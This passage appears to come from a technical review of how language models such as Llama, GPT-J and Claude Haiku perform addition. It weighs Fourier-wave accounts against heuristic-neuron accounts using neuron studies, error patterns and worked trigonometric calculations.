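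When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero on month questions, probability moved from the correct month to nearby months with the wrong parity, as expected if the neurons play their proposed role. For example, when the answer is February, January and March become more likely. The researchers describe the model's predictions as blurred.

Two odd numbers also have an even sum, but neither neuron's description covers that case, so the neurons' activity doesn't fully match the parity of the sum. The model might treat two odd numbers as the default when neither neuron is active, or other neurons might handle them.

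### Multiplying two readings

The arrows show how the neurons' outputs combine, but not how each neuron gets the right activation from two separate numbers. Llama's gating may explain this, because each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one made with a gate vector and the other with an "up" vector. The gate reading first passes through SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero.

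Some neurons read one input with the gate vector and the other with the up vector, and Feucht and colleagues call their activation patterns "split". On questions about hours, neuron 8887's gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its up reading responds when the offset is 1 modulo 5, such as 6 or 11 hours. The product of the two readings is large only for one combination of residues, so the neuron behaves much like a lookup-table feature.

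The researchers classed 17 of the 28 neurons as split on the hours task. Their criterion requires each of a neuron's two vectors to overlap at least 50 per cent more with one input's directions than with the other's. As stated, it doesn't require the two vectors to favour different inputs, so fewer than 17 may read a different input with each vector. The other 11 neurons are mixed, meaning both readings depend on both inputs. On plain addition, all 28 are mixed.

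The paper shows these patterns in heat maps and suggests that multiplication helps the model combine the inputs. It does not derive the sum from them. The following calculation goes further than the paper and only illustrates how a split neuron could produce a wave in $a+b$. Suppose that the gate reading is $\cos(wa)$, the up reading is $\cos(wb)$, and SiLU changes nothing. Then the activation is

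$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb)=\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(a+b)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)$$

The first term is the one the model needs. The second depends on the difference between the numbers, and another neuron can cancel it. If that neuron reads the two sines and has a fixed vector in the opposite direction, the pair contributes

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)=\cos\big(w(a+b)\big)$$

For 18 and 4 on the circle of period 5, the cosines are −0.809 and 0.309 and the sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The product of the cosines is −0.25 and the product of the sines is 0.559, so the difference is −0.809, the cosine of 144 degrees. Two more neurons, each multiplying a sine by a cosine, would give the sine of the same angle. The Clock algorithm uses this multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, whose neurons have no gate.

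In the real neurons, SiLU suppresses much of the negative half of the gate's wave. This leaves some of the useful term but adds other waves that the rest of the group must cancel. Mixed neurons could also supply the useful term, because if both readings are $\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)$, their product contains $2\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$.

Small networks that square their neurons' inputs work this way. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about such networks trained on modular addition. If the network is wide enough and separates right from wrong answers by the largest possible margin, each neuron reads the two numbers as cosines and writes a third cosine, all with the same frequency. The third cosine's shift is the sum of the other two shifts.

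Researchers could check for a similar relation in Llama by fitting waves to the gate and up readings of the 28 neurons, then testing whether the shifts predict the direction of each neuron's arrow. If the shifts do predict it, the neurons carry out trigonometry as a group. If the readings look more like switches that respond to one residue each, a small lookup table would describe the neurons better.

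### Steering and the step from 14 to February

The waves have a causal role, but the evidence for it has an important weakness. To steer answers by changing the angles of the waves at layer 18, the researchers also had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, steering worked for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues think the waves alone may not fully override what later layers compute. Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

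The study covers one model and examines neurons in only one of its 32 layers. All its tasks involve addition, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons are used for subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July. They might be, since Nikankin and colleagues found that most of the important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B also matter for subtraction.

The researchers also leave open how the model turns 14 into February. Llama does poorly when a sum goes past December, and also on explicit modular arithmetic, including modulo 12. It could subtract 12 from the sum, or it could have learned separately that 13 means January and 14 means February. Learned pairs would fit the drop in accuracy from 68 per cent for sums between 12 and 24 to 31 per cent for larger sums. But nobody has yet traced the layers that do the conversion.

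## What wrong answers reveal about the mechanism

Mistakes also provide evidence, because different methods of adding should produce different errors. Someone who adds 47 and 38 in columns and forgets the carry gets 75, while someone who estimates along a number line might get 84 or 87. Most of the patching experiments used only sums that the models get right, so the wrong answers are largely new evidence.

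GPT-J got 19.5 per cent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums wrong. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were exactly 10 too high.

### Dropped carries in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations for answers that were 10 too low. GPT-J might fail to carry when it builds the helix for the sum, or its later layers might misread a correct helix. A carry can be dropped only if the units digits add up to 10 or more, as in 47 plus 38, so the researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether such problems were more common among these errors than among the other answers. They found no significant difference and concluded that this falsifies the first explanation.

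The non-significant result makes dropped carries unlikely as the main cause, though it can't falsify that hypothesis by itself. The percentages imply that at least 440 answers were 10 too low. If dropped carries had caused them all, the units digits would add up to 10 or more in every case, compared with 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The test is very unlikely to have missed a difference that large, but it could have missed a small share of errors caused by dropped carries.

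### Why a miss by 10 is the likeliest

The second explanation fits GPT-J's final logits. Across the possible answers from 0 to 198, the logits' strongest period was most often 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also had high logits.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the helix leads to this. Score each candidate by adding one cosine for each of the helix's four periods, where $d$ is the candidate's distance from the right answer:

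$$S(d)=\cos\frac{2\pi d}{2}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{5}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{100}$$

| Distance | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
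| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

A candidate off by 10 matches the right answer on the three short waves and loses only 0.19 on the period-100 wave. A candidate off by 1 loses 2.88 in total, so noise would have to be about 15 times as large to put it ahead of the right answer. Even a miss by 50 scores higher than a miss by 1 or 2. These scores assume equal weights, which is a simplification, but the period-100 wave would need about 15 times the weight of each of the others before a miss by 1 scored as well as a miss by 10.

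An answer off by 100, such as Llama's echo of 114 instead of 14, would tie with the right answer on the helix's periodic terms, so the helix needs its linear term to separate the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that 200 is a common period in the tokens that late neurons promote, and a wave with that period reaches its lowest point 100 away from its peak.

The score is symmetrical, so it doesn't explain why GPT-J's answers are more often too low than too high. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the logits for each problem, it almost always sloped downwards, which favours smaller numbers. On the scale of the score above, a slope of 0.02 per number would be enough to put the candidate 10 below ahead of the right answer. They also use this bias to explain why GPT-J errs mostly on large operands. That is less convincing, because a constant slope favours the number 10 below by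 the same amount whether the answer is 40 or 180.

A bag of heuristics can produce the same errors. Suppose the answer is 66 and six equally strong rules promote it: even numbers, residue 1 modulo 5, a last digit of 6, and the intervals 40 to 70, 50 to 80 and 60 to 90. Then 76 fits five of them, while 67 fits only the three intervals. But Nikankin and colleagues' list also includes residues modulo 3, 4 and 6. If those rules mattered as much as the others, an error of 12 would be at least as likely as an error of 10.

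GPT-J's errors therefore slightly favour the Fourier account. The helix's periods were derived from how GPT-J represents numbers, not from its errors, and they imply errors of 10 without further assumptions. The heuristic account needs the extra assumption that the important residue rules are those that suit base 10. But the score depends only on how GPT-J encodes the sum, not on how it computes it.

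### Rules that fit a failed problem

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B's heuristic neurons to find out why the model makes mistakes. The model might get a problem wrong because too few neurons have rules that fit it. Or enough neurons might fit, but some stay inactive when they should respond, or their value vectors promote the right answer too weakly.

In a comparison of 50 prompts that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average. But those neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly lower. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because the neurons promote the right answer too weakly, not because it has too few heuristics.

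The first result is evidence against the simplest version of the heuristic account, in which more matching rules make a right answer more likely. But if the sample pooled all four operators, the prompts the model got wrong probably included more multiplications, which could affect the count.

The heuristic account predicts the second result, but so do most other accounts, since a model that gets a problem wrong has given the right token a lower logit than some rival. The measurement also leaves out that rival. If the answer is 158 and the model writes 168, a neuron that promotes every number ending in 8 helps both equally, and only the difference between the two totals matters. A slight difference between two groups of 50 prompts is weak support for the heuristic account, and it doesn't count against the Fourier account.

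### Carrying from one token to the next

Both main studies used numbers that fit into one token, so neither shows how a model passes a carry between tokens. A model writes a long answer from left to right, so it has to account for a carry before it writes the digits that cause it.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, which has a separate token for each digit, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. Most wrong digits were off by one. They explain these errors with what they call the carry potential, which is the total of all the columns to the right of a digit, measured in units of that digit's place. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds place is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1.

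They propose that the model estimates this quantity with some random noise and then rounds it down. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the carry potential and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P=Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The best fit to the model's errors has $\sigma$ at about 0.05, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. At that noise level, a carry potential of 1.51 is almost perfectly safe, but one of 1.96 gives a wrong carry about 21 per cent of the time. The fitted noise rises to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. With five numbers, even a carry potential of 1.5 would fail nearly 5 per cent of the time.

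Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the column's own sum and the incoming carry from the last layer. Recomputing each digit from these two readings gave the right answer 86.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the decoded column sum with the true one raised accuracy to 90.5 per cent, while replacing the decoded carry raised it to 96.0 per cent, so the carry was evidently the less accurate of the two readings.

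GPT-J's errors look much like Qwen's, because an answer that is 10 too low often has a tens digit one too low. But GPT-J's errors show no clear link to carrying, while Qwen's cluster where the carry is hard to determine. Tokenization may explain the difference, because GPT-J selects among whole numbers and Qwen has to compute each carry separately.

Long waves or a linear component would explain a graded carry signal more naturally than a set of on-off rules would. But many overlapping range rules could also produce a graded estimate, and Wen and colleagues did not trace the components that compute the carry. Their results are therefore only weak evidence for the Fourier account.

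### Close carries and misaligned numbers

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 random problems for each length. The models were current in 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the newest ones add.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5. One kind, the close-carry error, occurs when a column adds up to 9 and the model carries, or when it adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. The noisy-carry model predicts these errors because the carry potential is near a whole number in both cases. Most of Claude's errors were close-carry errors.

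Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors occur largely independently. If each close carry fails with probability $p$, a model solves a problem with $n$ of them correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 0.02, it would solve 74 per cent of problems with 15 close carries. On problems with exactly 15, the position of the first error often roughly matched what independence predicts, although several models did better on the last close carry.

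The other common mistake was misalignment, in which the model shifts one number to the left or right before adding. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number three places to the left would begin its answer with 555678. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted by three digits, and the Gemini models by one. This matches their tokenizers, since GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 read digits in groups of three and the Gemini models appear to read each digit separately.

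GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, starting from the left, so a ten-digit number ends with a token for a single digit. It was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help as long as they are all the same length.

Misalignment errors are weak evidence for or against either account of addition. If attention delivers the operands to the MLPs in larger models, as it does in Llama 3 8B, the MLPs could produce a misaligned answer by correctly adding the wrong pair of tokens.

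### Products with the right parity

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the noisy-carry model also explains multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. For two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry curve fitted worse than a flat line, with an $R^2$ of −1.74. This may be because multiplication involves several partial products and much larger carries than addition. The carry potential at the hundreds place is 17 in 99 × 99, but it is always below 3 when three numbers are added.

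Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7 per cent of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one. Random errors would match about 44 per cent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one instead.

From the helix's short-period waves, we would expect wrong answers to have the right parity. If we score a single digit by adding the cosines of its error for periods 2, 5 and 10, every wrong digit with the right parity scores 0.5. A digit that is off by 1 scores 0.12, and those off by 3 or 5 score below zero. But rules about residues could have the same effect. For example, a product's last digit and its residue modulo 4 determine whether its tens digit is odd or even.

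The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The last two solved fewer than 30 per cent of the problems, so their errors may have been closer to guesses. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models represent parity more reliably than the exact digit, but they did not check this inside the models. The pattern is evidence for a separate parity signal, but it doesn't favour either account of how the model computes that signal.

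### Sums longer than the training examples

If a model has learned a general rule for addition, the rule should still work when the numbers get longer. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect this to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only added numbers below 57, and always correctly, their answers fit both addition and "quus", an invented operation that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Their past answers alone therefore can't show which rule they were following, and Barman et al. argue that the same is true of a model's correct answers.

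They fine-tuned small models on additions up to a maximum number of digits, which was 15 for Llama 3.2 1B and 20 for Qwen3 0.6B, and then tested them on longer numbers. Some versions also received wave features for each number, along with extra training on properties such as carries. Another version received column positions, which mark the place of each digit in its number. The table shows the percentage of sums that each version got exactly right:

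| Model | Version | Trained lengths (%) | 1–2 digits longer (%) | 3–4 digits longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Plain | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wave features | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Plain | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Wave features | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Column positions | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

The wave features also made the last digit of the sum easier to read from Llama's activations with a linear probe, whose accuracy rose from 12.7 per cent, barely above guessing, to 84.8 per cent. But the model still got almost all sums three or four digits longer than its training examples wrong, so a better periodic code is not enough for general addition. It may not be necessary within the training range either, since Llama without these features got 94 per cent of those sums right. It must then produce the last digit at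 a point, or in a form, that the probe missed.

Whether these failures are evidence against an algorithm depends on how "algorithm" is defined. Nikankin and colleagues require an algorithm to work on any numbers, and by that standard these models don't have one. But a method can be exact over a limited range. For example, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display uses an algorithm even though it can't add nine-digit numbers.

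The column positions raised Qwen's accuracy on the longest sums from 0 to 34.20 per cent, even though they contain no instructions for carrying. This suggests that part of the problem lies outside the addition itself. Without the positions, Qwen probably failed on some of these sums because it couldn't match the digits that belonged together. Barman and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but they acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate representing a longer number from applying the rule to it.

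Barman and colleagues also look at how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. They expect a model that follows a rule to get worse gradually, and they take a sudden collapse just past the training range as a sign that it has learned something narrower. Accuracy did decline gradually when they gave larger models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent with 5 digits to 39 per cent with 35. If its error rate per digit had stayed constant, accuracy would have fallen to 48 per cent, so an unreliable general procedure could explain most of the decline. Yet at 5 digits, only 24 of the model's 90 correct sums came with correct steps, so it usually wasn't following the rule exactly even when its answer was right.

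Errors on numbers that span several tokens do little to distinguish the helix account from the bag of heuristics, because neither predicts that a model will handle such numbers correctly. A model could add correctly within each token, whether by combining angles or by applying many accurate rules, and still fail to carry from one token to the next.

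## Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

The two accounts are hard to compare directly because the studies behind them used different models, numbers and prompts, and measured different quantities. The table lists the main set-ups.

| Study | Main model | Numbers | Prompt | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on sums | 0 to 260 | "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" | Number logits from whole MLP and attention layers |
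| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0 to 300 | "226-68=" | Each neuron's activation, multiplied by the right answer's logit for rules about results |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 0 to 99 | "Output ONLY a number. 3+63=" | Each neuron's preactivation |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | "calc: 36+59=" | Activations of learned features that stand in for neurons |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 100 | "6+8=" and questions about months, weekdays and hours | Activations of neurons in layer 18 and the directions of their value vectors |

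Accuracy depends on the test conditions even when the model is the same. GPT-J got 23 per cent of additions right for Nikankin and colleagues and 80.5 per cent for Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Pythia-6.9B got 30 and 77.2 per cent respectively. The two studies used different prompts and different numbers, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much worse results without the instruction in their prompt. The numbers may matter too, because only about 11 per cent of Nikankin and colleagues' sums have both numbers below 100, and GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

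The teams also looked at different layers. Nikankin and colleagues searched for neurons starting at the earliest layer where a probe could read the answer, layer 17 in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark assign nine of the eleven layers searched to the output stage. Both teams would expect neurons there to respond to properties of the result and promote numbers with those properties, so they disagree less about GPT-J than their papers' titles suggest.

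### Writing a rule as waves

A rule about last digits is also a sum of waves. Let $R(n)$ be 1 if $n$ has residue $r$ modulo 10, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R(n)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-r)}{10}$$

The term for $k=0$ is constant. The terms for $k=1$ and $k=9$ have period 10, those for 2 and 8 have period 5, those for 3 and 7 have period 10/3, those for 4 and 6 have period 2.5, and the term for 5 has period 2.

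Take the rule "ends in 8". For 158, $n-r$ is 150, so all ten cosines are 1 and $R$ is 1. For 159, after adding together the two terms of each shared period, we get

$$\frac{1}{10}(1+1.618+0.618-0.618-1.618-1)=0$$

A neuron that follows this rule exactly therefore has waves of equal size at periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5, and a wave half that size at period 2. The helix leaves out periods 10/3 and 2.5. Without them, the formula still peaks at numbers that end in 8, but it describes a smooth preference instead of a strict rule. Its value is 0.6 for numbers that end in 8, 0.22 for those that end in 7 or 9, and at most 0.1 for the rest.

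A neuron's nonlinear function can do the opposite and turn a smooth wave into a sharp rule. Suppose a neuron's preactivation for a number $n$ is $\cos(2\pi(n-8)/10)-0.9$. It is 0.1 when $n$ ends in 8, −0.09 when $n$ ends in 7 or 9, and lower for other last digits. With ReLU, the neuron is active only when $n$ ends in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who recorded preactivations, would correctly describe this neuron as a wave, and Nikankin and colleagues, who recorded activations, would correctly describe it as a residue rule.

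Range rules consist mostly of long waves. For the rule "between 150 and 180", applied to the numbers from 0 to 999, waves with periods longer than 31 account for about 90 per cent of the variation, and those with periods longer than 10 for about 97 per cent. This fits the division between rough size and residue that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. But the 90 per cent is spread over 32 periods, so a handful of waves can't reproduce the interval's sharp edges.

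### Why translation alone proves nothing

The serious objection to this translation is that a Fourier transform can rewrite any list of values as waves, even a list of random numbers. We therefore learn nothing about the model from the fact that a wave description exists.

One of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for division shows how easy it is to find a wave that fits. The neuron is active for the seemingly unrelated quotients 1, 2, 7 and 8. A wave of period 6 that peaks at 1.5 has the value 0.87 at all four and is zero or negative at every other number from 0 to 9. Nobody has suggested that Llama divides with waves of period 6. The wave fits because there are many waves to choose from and only ten numbers to match. We would take it seriously only if the neuron also responded to 13 and 14.

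The same objection applies to heuristics. We can describe any pattern over pairs of numbers as a collection of narrow rules, with one rule for each pair if necessary. So neither account gains support just because its terms can also describe the other's findings.

Spectral spikes don't help to choose between the accounts either. The proof by Fu and colleagues implies that any model with easily readable last digits will have these spikes, whether it adds angles or applies rules.

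In the work on GPT-J and Llama, the Fourier account includes three falsifiable claims: a few periods are enough, neurons with the same period write to the same plane, and the network works in stages.

### Are a few periods enough?

Results from GPT-J support this claim fairly well, since Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula keeps about 75 per cent of the performance with only 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. An arbitrary pattern would not compress that far. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 addition neurons have only six distinct periods, all of which divide 100.

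Some heuristic neurons don't fit this picture. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8, but 8 does not divide 100 and is not one of the six periods. Nikankin and colleagues say they left 12, 14 and everything from 16 upwards off their list of divisors because no neuron matched them, which suggests that some neurons did match divisors they kept, such as 7, 11 and 13.

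However, their list covers all four operators. For addition alone, Arora and colleagues found no such neurons for 3, 7 or 9 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the claim may hold for addition but not for arithmetic in general.

### Do neurons with the same period share a plane?

The best evidence comes from the 28 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, each of which writes mainly to the plane for its own period. Value vectors from different groups are also perpendicular to one another.

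A neuron that promoted exactly the numbers ending in 8 would have to write to the planes for several periods at once. These neurons therefore look more like parts of a wave code than like sharp digit rules. But the researchers selected them because they write to the directions that carry the answer, so other neurons in the model may be sharper. In layer 21 of the Instruct version, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributes almost only to sums ending in 1.

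The evidence from GPT-J is less direct. The helix's components for different periods lie in mostly perpendicular directions, although the sine of period 100 overlaps with the linear component. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test whether neurons with the same period write to a common plane.

### Does the network work in stages?

All the detailed studies suggest that the steps of the computation happen in some order. In GPT-J, the neurons' main input changes from the two operands to their sum at layer 19. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lookup-table features come between the operand features and the sum features.

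Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and found more evidence that the steps of addition happen in order. One probe was trained to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. Its accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100 per cent from layer 19. Probes for carries reached similar accuracy by layer 19. The individual digits of the sum became reliably readable only after layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct token first ranked top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

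The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so that digit is readable by layer 19 when the other two are fixed. If the model had a clean circle of period 10 there, a probe should be able to read the last digit for sums of any size. Somewhat surprisingly, Yan's digit probes needed later layers, although *Arithmetic in the Wild* recovered such a circle at layer 18 of a closely related model. The two studies used different prompts and numbers, which may explain the difference.

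These results are evidence against the heuristic account's claim that the rules combine in no particular order. They provide little evidence about what happens within a stage, since a model could apply separate rules to the operands and then another set of rules to the result.

### Rules that a few waves describe badly

The rule for identical operands, for example, depends on the difference between the two numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has no terms for the difference. In subtraction the difference is the result, so the rule amounts to "the result is 0". Nikankin and colleagues' algorithm also gave their example neuron that label. A rule that picks out a single number contains every period at equal strength, so a few periods cannot describe it well. The neuron is less exact than its label, since its value vector also promotes small numbers such as 2 and 4.

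Rules about the tens digit are only partly captured by waves of these periods. The rule "the tens digit is 6" repeats every 100 numbers, but it contains no wave of period 2, 5 or 10, because such waves average out over each run of ten consecutive numbers. Of the helix's four periods, only 100 contributes, and it accounts for about 22 per cent of the rule's variation. The six periods found in Llama account for 50 per cent. Rules about first digits, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku for numbers that start with 9, are even harder to fit because they have no fixed period.

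The multi-result neurons also pose a more basic problem for the Fourier account. They occur only in division, and nobody has proposed a full trigonometric method for division. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested division by 5, but only to see how well the helix captures the number being divided.

Some Fourier findings are hard to restate as rules for individual neurons. In Llama's period-5 group, for example, the neurons' combined arrow can point to a residue that no single neuron favours, which a list of each neuron's rules would leave out.

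### One procedure in small networks

McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that waves and detectors are two descriptions of one procedure, at least in small networks. They trained networks with one to four layers on modular addition, including the Clock and Pizza designs, and modelled each neuron in the first layer with three waves of the same frequency $f$:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-s_A)}{n},\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi f(b-s_B)}{n},\qquad \alpha\cos\frac{2\pi f(c-s_A-s_B)}{n}$$

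The neuron adds the first two waves, which depend on the inputs $a$ and $b$. The third wave describes how strongly the neuron promotes each candidate answer $c$. Here $n$ is the modulus, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are shifts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the output.

Such a neuron is also a detector. For example, the wave for one input with modulus 66, frequency 11 and no shift repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same residue modulo 6. Such a set of numbers is called a coset. With modulus 67, the wave no longer repeats exactly every six numbers. It is at 99.6 per cent of its peak for 6 and 98 per cent for 12, and it falls further with each step of six. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers on which the neuron is active an approximate coset.

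The networks find the answer where several of these sets overlap, so McCracken and colleagues call the procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They regard Clock and Pizza networks as different implementations of this procedure.

They also proved that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that with five randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer, which scores 5, beats every other answer by at least 0.25. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

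In a related paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the result geometrically. Two numbers, each on its own circle, together define a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers claim that the networks approximate the map that adds the two angles, which takes each point on the torus to a point on a single circle.

It is less clear how far any of this applies to pretrained models, though there is some similarity. In the deeper transformers that McCracken and colleagues trained, first-layer neurons follow waves in the separate inputs, and waves in the sum appear only in later layers, as in GPT-J.

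But all their evidence comes from networks trained only on modular addition. They expect the idea to extend to other mathematical groups, in which combining two members always gives another member. The numbers from 0 to 300 don't form a group under ordinary addition, because 300 plus 300 falls outside the set. Ordinary addition also requires the size of the answer, not just its residues. For 1,000 numbers, the same formula gives six frequencies, which happens to be the number of periods found in Llama. But Llama's six are not random, so the formula does not apply to them.

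McCracken and colleagues showed that a set of detectors can implement a trigonometric procedure. Whether Llama's detectors do so depends on how their waves and shifts fit together.

### What the researchers say about each other's work

Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" because many other features contribute across the four operators, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. On this view, a heuristic neuron may well take waves as its input, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. The accounts conflict over the further claim that one procedure on angles produces the answer.

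Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one method in an ensemble. If so, some of Llama's neurons could carry out trigonometry while others follow independent rules.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be part of the digit circuits they describe rather than an alternative to them. For example, a neuron for residue 4 modulo 5 may belong to the units circuit, and a neuron for results from 200 to 290 may belong to the circuits for the higher digits. Nikankin and colleagues called the heuristics unrelated, but a later account by Naganna and colleagues describes specialised neurons that cooperate.

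Yan divides earlier work more sharply, into two opposing camps, with Kantamneni and Tegmark on the side of algorithms and Nikankin and colleagues on the side of heuristics. Yan puts work on how models represent numbers in a separate group. The division is hard to maintain even within the paper, which cites Zhou and colleagues both in support of heuristics and for Fourier features. Yan concludes that Llama computes its answers and does not just recall them, but this doesn't favour either camp, because Nikankin and colleagues also reject pure memorisation.

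The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models produce answers through coalitions of parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that such a coalition can amount to understanding. They judge this by whether the mechanisms together reflect the structure of the subject and reliably control the answer over a stated range of cases.

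They warn against the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", which is inferring that a model has no sound method because it uses a crude rule. Their example is Haiku's sum of 36 and 59, in which two imprecise pathways together produce an exact answer. This is a good argument against treating "heuristic" as a synonym for "unreliable", but it doesn't show that every bag of heuristics is sound, and GPT-J's 23 per cent shows that some are not.

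Queloz and Beckmann are less careful about the evidence on Llama. They describe the 28 neurons as a general and reliable circuit that handles all kinds of addition, but the model still gets 24 per cent of sums right without them, and the tests of plain addition covered only numbers up to 100. They also credit both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark with finding that language models represent numbers on several circles, but Nikankin and colleagues reported neurons that follow rules and did not report any circles.

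Their framework distinguishes a model that lacks a sound mechanism from one that has it but fails to use it in some conditions. This distinction can help interpret the two results for GPT-J. The model may have the same mechanism in both studies, and the instruction may only make it more likely to use that mechanism.

### The facts and the word "algorithm"

Some of the disagreement would remain even if researchers knew everything about the neurons. If ten neurons each received a wave of period 10 and each was active for a different last digit, one researcher could call them ten heuristics, and another could call them a circle that the model reads at ten points. No experiment could settle which name is right, because both researchers would predict the same behaviour.

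Whether a mechanism counts as an "algorithm" also depends on the definition. Even a perfect Clock in Llama 3 8B would not meet Nikankin and colleagues' strict definition, because the model can't write a sum above 999 as one token, but the Clock would meet Kantamneni and Tegmark's looser one.

Other questions have factual answers, such as whether neurons respond gradually to neighbouring numbers or switch on and off, and whether their errors cancel because their waves are suitably spaced or each neuron contributes on its own. Both accounts can explain GPT-J's errors of 10 and the results of knocking out heuristic neurons, so this evidence doesn't settle these questions. The table lists some experiments for which the accounts predict different results.

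| Experiment | Expected if the neurons add angles together | Expected if they follow separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fit waves and rules to the same activations, with equally many adjustable numbers, and predict new sums | Waves predict better | Rules predict better |
| Measure periods 10/3 and 2.5 in the combined output of the neurons that supply the last digit | Both are weak compared with period 10 | Both are about as strong as period 10 |
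| Insert the code for a number such as 63.5 | The code for the sum moves by half a step | The code stays near one whole number, then jumps to the next |
| Remove a few neurons that share a period | Errors spread to many residues, in directions that the remaining arrows predict | Errors occur mainly on sums that fit the removed rules |

Gupta and colleagues ran a test like the third one on weekdays and found abrupt jumps between days, but a model might treat numbers differently. In all four experiments, researchers would need to examine the layers where the sum first appears. The layers near the output must produce a single token, so their neurons may seem to follow sharp rules even if earlier layers added angles.

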